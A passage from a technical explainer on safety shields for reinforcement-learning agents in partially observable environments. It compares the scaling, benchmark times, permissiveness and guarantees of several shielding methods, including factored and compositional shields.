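All these results assume that the graph is known. Learning it from data is difficult because, without further assumptions, no number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for fully observed systems in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A common solution is to assume that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. If the minimum is 1%, for instance, trying an action 459 times reduces the chance of missing a particular possible outcome to below 1%.

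Their own shield replaces each unknown probability with a confidence interval and assumes the worst case within the intervals. It guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the agent stays safe with at least a required probability. In their experiments, the shield met this requirement wherever they had enough data to build it, though with few samples it was so restrictive that the agent collected less reward. Shields built from single best estimates of the probabilities often missed the requirement when data were limited.

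Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also treat fully observed systems but assume the graph is known. Their shield estimates the transition probabilities while the agent explores, and becomes less strict as the estimates improve. These estimates matter when the user accepts a small risk and wants to know which actions stay within it, but an almost-sure shield would not need them.

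*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) considers an agent that knows how its actions work but perceives the world through a neural network that sometimes misreads its camera images. The paper calls the support-based shield sound but potentially too conservative to be usable. If the network could mistake any state for any other, however rarely, no observation would remove a state from the belief support, and the shield would have to allow for all of them.

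Scarbro and Mangal instead estimate how often the network makes each mistake, again with confidence intervals, and compute bounds on the agent's belief. Their shield permits an action if its probability of being safe meets a chosen threshold under every belief within these bounds. In one of their examples, an agent has a 40% to 60% probability of being in state 1, and is otherwise in state 2. It then receives an observation that is more common in state 1, which raises the range to 54% to 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1, their shield permits it at a threshold of 50% and blocks it at 60%. A support-based shield would block it at both thresholds, because state 2 is still possible.

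The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. It covers a limited number of steps, allows some risk, and holds only with high probability over the data used to estimate the network's mistakes. The bounds also take a lot of computation. The method was practical on the smaller test problems but not on the largest, which required a sampling-based version without the same guarantee.

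## How large a problem can the method handle?

Computing the winning region for a shield gets harder as the POMDP grows. Junges and colleagues tested their method on two instances of each of six kinds of grid world. They used a single core of a MacBook Pro and limited each run to 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. Their code is in a public archive, *Experiments for 'Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs'* (2021).

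Three of the problems, Refuel, Obstacle and Evade, appeared in the previous section. In Avoid, a robot has to keep its distance from agents that patrol fixed routes at uncertain speeds. In Intercept, it has to meet another agent before that agent leaves the grid through one of two exits. In Rocks, it has to fetch a valuable rock without picking up a dangerous one, and can tell them apart only by testing them from an adjacent cell. The first number in a name such as Refuel(6,8) is the width of the grid. Some problems have a second number for another setting, which in Refuel is the battery's capacity.

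### The two rivals

Junges and colleagues compared their method with the one-shot SAT method, which requires the user to choose the number of memory states and the maximum path length *k*. They ran the one-shot method once with the smallest values that worked for each instance, which they found by hand, and once with two memory states and *k* = 30 for every instance. The times for the hand-tuned runs don't include the time spent finding those values.

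Junges and colleagues also compared their method with a model checker, a program that checks whether a system meets a specification. It solves the belief-support MDP directly, so it always finds the maximal winning region if it finishes. There are far too many supports to list, so they used decision diagrams, which store a set as a graph and merge repeated parts. These diagrams can be tiny for a very regular set, even one with trillions of members, but enormous for an irregular one.

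They represented each support as a string of bits, one for each POMDP state, and split each move into two steps. Suppose the agent in the cheese maze, which has 11 cells and so 11 bits, goes north from {6, 7, 8}. The first step records the action and picks one of the three possible observations, say that of cell 3. The second step sets each cell's bit to 1 if the cell shows this observation and the agent could have reached it by going north from the old support. Only the bit for cell 3 becomes 1. Because exact probabilities don't matter, they give every possible observation the same placeholder probability, which keeps the diagram smaller.

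The number of transitions in this description grows with the square of the number of observations. Avoid(7,4) has 8,584 observations, whose square is about 74 million. A short description can also lead to a huge diagram. The model checker ran out of memory on Obstacle(8), which has only 65 states and four observations.

### The results

All times in the table are in seconds. "Time" and "memory" mean a run hit that limit, and "none" means no policy exists with the preset values. A complete run of the new method continues until the solver finds nothing to add. The next column gives the time the method took to find a policy that wins from the initial states.

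| Problem | States | Belief supports | New method, complete run | New method, first policy | One-shot, tuned | One-shot, preset | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks(4) | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 | 17 | 120 | time | 400 |
| Rocks(6) | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 | 226 | time | time | time |
| Refuel(6,8) | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 219 |
| Refuel(7,7) | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3 | 2 | <1 | 37 | memory |
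| Evade(6,2) | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 142 | 49 | 12 | time | time |
| Evade(7,2) | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 613 | 576 | 270 | time | time |
| Avoid(6,3) | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 167 | 10 | 22 | time | time |
| Avoid(7,4) | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 | 40 | 53 | time | time |
| Intercept(7,1) | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 116 | 11 | 8 | 28 | time |
| Intercept(7,2) | 4,705 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 86 | 2 | 1 | 18 | time |
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 | <1 | 1 | none | 6 |
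| Obstacle(8) | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 30 | <1 | 195 | none | memory |

The new method completed all twelve runs, though three of them took more than ten minutes. It beat the hand-tuned one-shot method at finding a policy from the initial states on six instances, lost on five and tied on one. Its biggest wins were in Rocks and Obstacle, where the one-shot method needs extra memory. For Obstacle(8), the one-shot method needed five memory states and a *k* of 50. For Rocks(6), Junges and colleagues found no values that worked within the time limit.

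The new method was slower on both Evade and both Intercept instances. In Evade, a memoryless policy is enough, and the new method found one with its first call to the solver. It therefore gained nothing from shortcuts but still had the overhead.

The one-shot method would perform much worse for a user who did not know the right values in advance. With the preset values, it found a policy on only four instances, and it took longer than the new method on all four. On Evade(6,2), the one-shot method took 12 seconds with one memory state and *k* = 20, but timed out with two memory states and *k* = 30.

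The model checker finished on three instances, and on these a complete run of the new method was 3 to 37 times faster.

### Why the number of supports is a poor measure of difficulty

The algorithm takes under 13 minutes on Rocks(6), which has about 7.7 × 10²⁵ belief supports. It builds its formula from the POMDP's states and transitions instead of listing supports, and Rocks(6) has only 816 states and 7,292 transitions. The result can also take little memory to store. If a whole set of 86 states that look alike is winning, the algorithm can store all of its roughly 7.7 × 10²⁵ subsets as one string of bits.

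The number of supports doesn't predict the running time, either. Obstacle(8) and Avoid(7,4) have about the same number, but one took 30 seconds and the other 745. Refuel(7,7) has more than 600 billion times as many supports as Evade(6,2), but it took 3 seconds, while Evade(6,2) took 142.

The running time depends more directly on how often the algorithm calls the solver and how long each call takes. Rocks(6) needed 13,650 calls, averaging 0.06 seconds each. Avoid(7,4) needed only 1,027, but its formula is larger and its calls averaged 0.7 seconds, so the two runs took almost equally long. The number of calls depends on how many policies it takes to cover the winning region, which is hard to guess from the model.

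### How complete are the regions?

The algorithm can stop before it finds the maximal winning region, but Junges and colleagues report that it found the maximal region on their test problems. There is little evidence for this, because they could compare the regions only on the three instances where the model checker finished.

In Rocks(6) and both instances of Evade and Avoid, the computed region contains roughly 90% or more of all belief supports, so it can miss at most about 10% of them. In the other four instances, Refuel(7,7), Obstacle(8) and both versions of Intercept, it contains well under 1%. Most of the remaining supports in those four may be losing, but the tests do not establish this.

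Stopping the algorithm early leaves a smaller region. For Avoid(7,4), the region had 6.9 × 10¹⁰ supports when the algorithm found its first policy after 40 seconds, and 2.9 × 10¹⁷ when the run finished. For Obstacle(8), it grew from 4.5 × 10⁹ to 3.8 × 10¹⁴. These counts exaggerate the difference, because adding one state to a set doubles the number of its subsets. Going from 32 states to 48, for example, raises the number of subsets from about 4.3 × 10⁹ to about 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

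It matters to a learning agent how many actions it can choose from. A shield's permissiveness along a path is the number of actions it permits, summed over all steps, divided by the total number available at those steps. For example, an agent in the cheese maze that goes from cell 3 to cell 7 and then to the cheese has three available actions in cell 3 and two in cell 7. With the region {3}, {7} and {10}, the shield permits one action in cell 3 and both in cell 7, so its permissiveness is 3/5. With the maximal region, it is 5/5. Junges and colleagues let shielded agents move at random through their grids and found that the larger regions gave the agents more freedom.

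### Splitting the model into rooms

Sheng and colleagues used the method to build shields for their planner, allowing an hour per region. The computation timed out on a version of Refuel(12,8) with 1,081 states and on two versions of Rocks with about 37,000 and 1.2 million states.

They got past these limits by splitting the POMDP into smaller models, an approach they call factored shielding. In a grid made up of four rooms, each room becomes a submodel. It also includes the cells just outside the room that the robot can reach in one move, and treats them as places where the run ends. The algorithm then works backwards from the goal:

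1. Compute a winning region for the room that contains the goal.
2. In each neighbouring room, treat the exits that lead into this winning region as goals, and compute a winning region for that room.
3. Whenever a room gains new goals, recompute its region and check its neighbours again. Stop when nothing changes.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the rooms' regions together form a productive winning region for the whole POMDP. From any support in a room's region, the robot has a path to an exit that is winning in the next room, and so on until it reaches the real goal. The method produced shields for all three problems that had timed out, including the one with 1.2 million states.

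The combined region can be smaller than the one for the undivided model. In their example, a robot that sometimes overshoots by one cell stands in the fourth cell of the top row, just inside the second room. If it goes east, it might slide into an obstacle in the sixth cell, and another obstacle is directly south. Its only safe move is west, back into the first room. From there it can go east again and may slide past the fourth cell into the fifth, where it can safely continue. If it stops in the fourth cell instead, it can go back and try again, so it almost surely succeeds.

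The method does not find this policy on the split model. The fourth cell is winning only if the cells to its west are, and vice versa. These cells belong to different rooms, so neither room's computation can add its part first. The original algorithm can also fail when two supports depend on each other, but splitting the model creates more cases where this can happen.

The shield added little planning time. In the largest Rocks problem, the planner took 0.87 seconds per step without a shield and 1.40 seconds with a shield that also checked simulated future moves. But shielding lowered the robot's average return from 1,008 to 540.

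### Compositional shields

The 2025 paper on compositional shields by Carr and colleagues also splits the POMDP, but differs when the agent does not know which part it is in. Each part has its own shield, which considers only the states in the belief support that belong to that part. The agent may take an action only if all of these shields permit it.

Junges, Jansen and Seshia split the grids by hand, using the four quadrants for Obstacle and Refuel. Evade and Intercept have two moving agents, so they used one submodel for each of the 16 combinations of the agents' quadrants. They ran the tests on a server processor with 32 GB of memory and allowed up to 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours. The table shows the larger instances, with times in seconds.

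| Problem | States in whole model | Time for a single shield | States in a submodel | Time for all sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 598 | 50 | 55 |
| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 |
| Refuel(10,12) | 1,201 | 816 | 651 | 150 |
| Refuel(16,18) | 4,609 | timed out | 1,235 | 860 |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 1,510 | 2,501 | 213 |
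| Evade(10,2) | 16,391 | timed out | 7,121 | 1,609 |
| Evade(16,2) | not known | timed out | 14,501 | 9,601 |
| Intercept(10,1) | 9,690 | 1,861 | 4,705 | 450 |
| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 |

The single-shield column best shows how far the 2021 method can go with more time. The method handled an Evade problem with over 10,000 states in 25 minutes, but failed on an Obstacle problem with 401 states even after 28 hours. In Obstacle, nearly all cells look the same to the agent. Even within one kind of problem, the number of states is only a rough guide to difficulty. The method solved this Refuel problem with 1,201 states in under 14 minutes, while the 1,081-state version that Sheng and colleagues used had timed out after an hour.

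Splitting the shield into sub-shields clearly helps. Where both approaches finished, computing the sub-shields was up to 11 times faster than computing a single shield, though it was slower on the smallest Obstacle problem. Three of the single-shield times on the smaller instances match those from the 2021 laptop to the second, so the comparison may mix results from different machines.

Carr and colleagues say their approach handles problems two orders of magnitude larger than a single shield can, but their state counts do not support this. The largest model of known size that they solved by splitting has 49,235 states, less than five times as many as the largest they solved with a single shield. They give no total for Evade(16,2), but if each of its 16 submodels has at most 14,501 states, the whole model has at most 232,016, about 22 times as many as the largest single-shield model. The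 claim might hold for the number of belief supports, but they do not report that number.

Their safety theorem covers only avoidance, so an agent that obeys all the sub-shields could still get stuck. This could happen if the two look-alike rooms with swapped doors belonged to different submodels. If the agent didn't know which room it was in, one shield would permit only the left door and the other only the right, leaving no door that both permit. In their learning experiments, agents with sub-shields never violated the specification, but they completed the task in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After training, both kinds of agent succeeded 95% of the time.

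### Larger tasks and partial guarantees

A more demanding task also makes the problem larger. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, consider tasks in linear temporal logic, which can express requirements such as visiting a place infinitely often. To track progress, they pair each POMDP state with the state of a small automaton, which can multiply the number of states by the size of the automaton. They use the belief-support MDP from the 2021 paper to identify winning supports, with a pruning step to reduce the work.

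Their planner can also use winning supports when the agent's own support is losing. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that it is in the room where the left door leads to the goal. Its support, which contains both rooms, is losing, but that room alone is a winning support. If the agent follows the policy for that room, it succeeds with a probability of at least 70%. Zhou and colleagues use such lower bounds, which can be computed from just the belief and the winning supports, as rewards to guide the planner's search. The planner can therefore act in situations that an almost-sure shield would rule out, but with a weaker guarantee.
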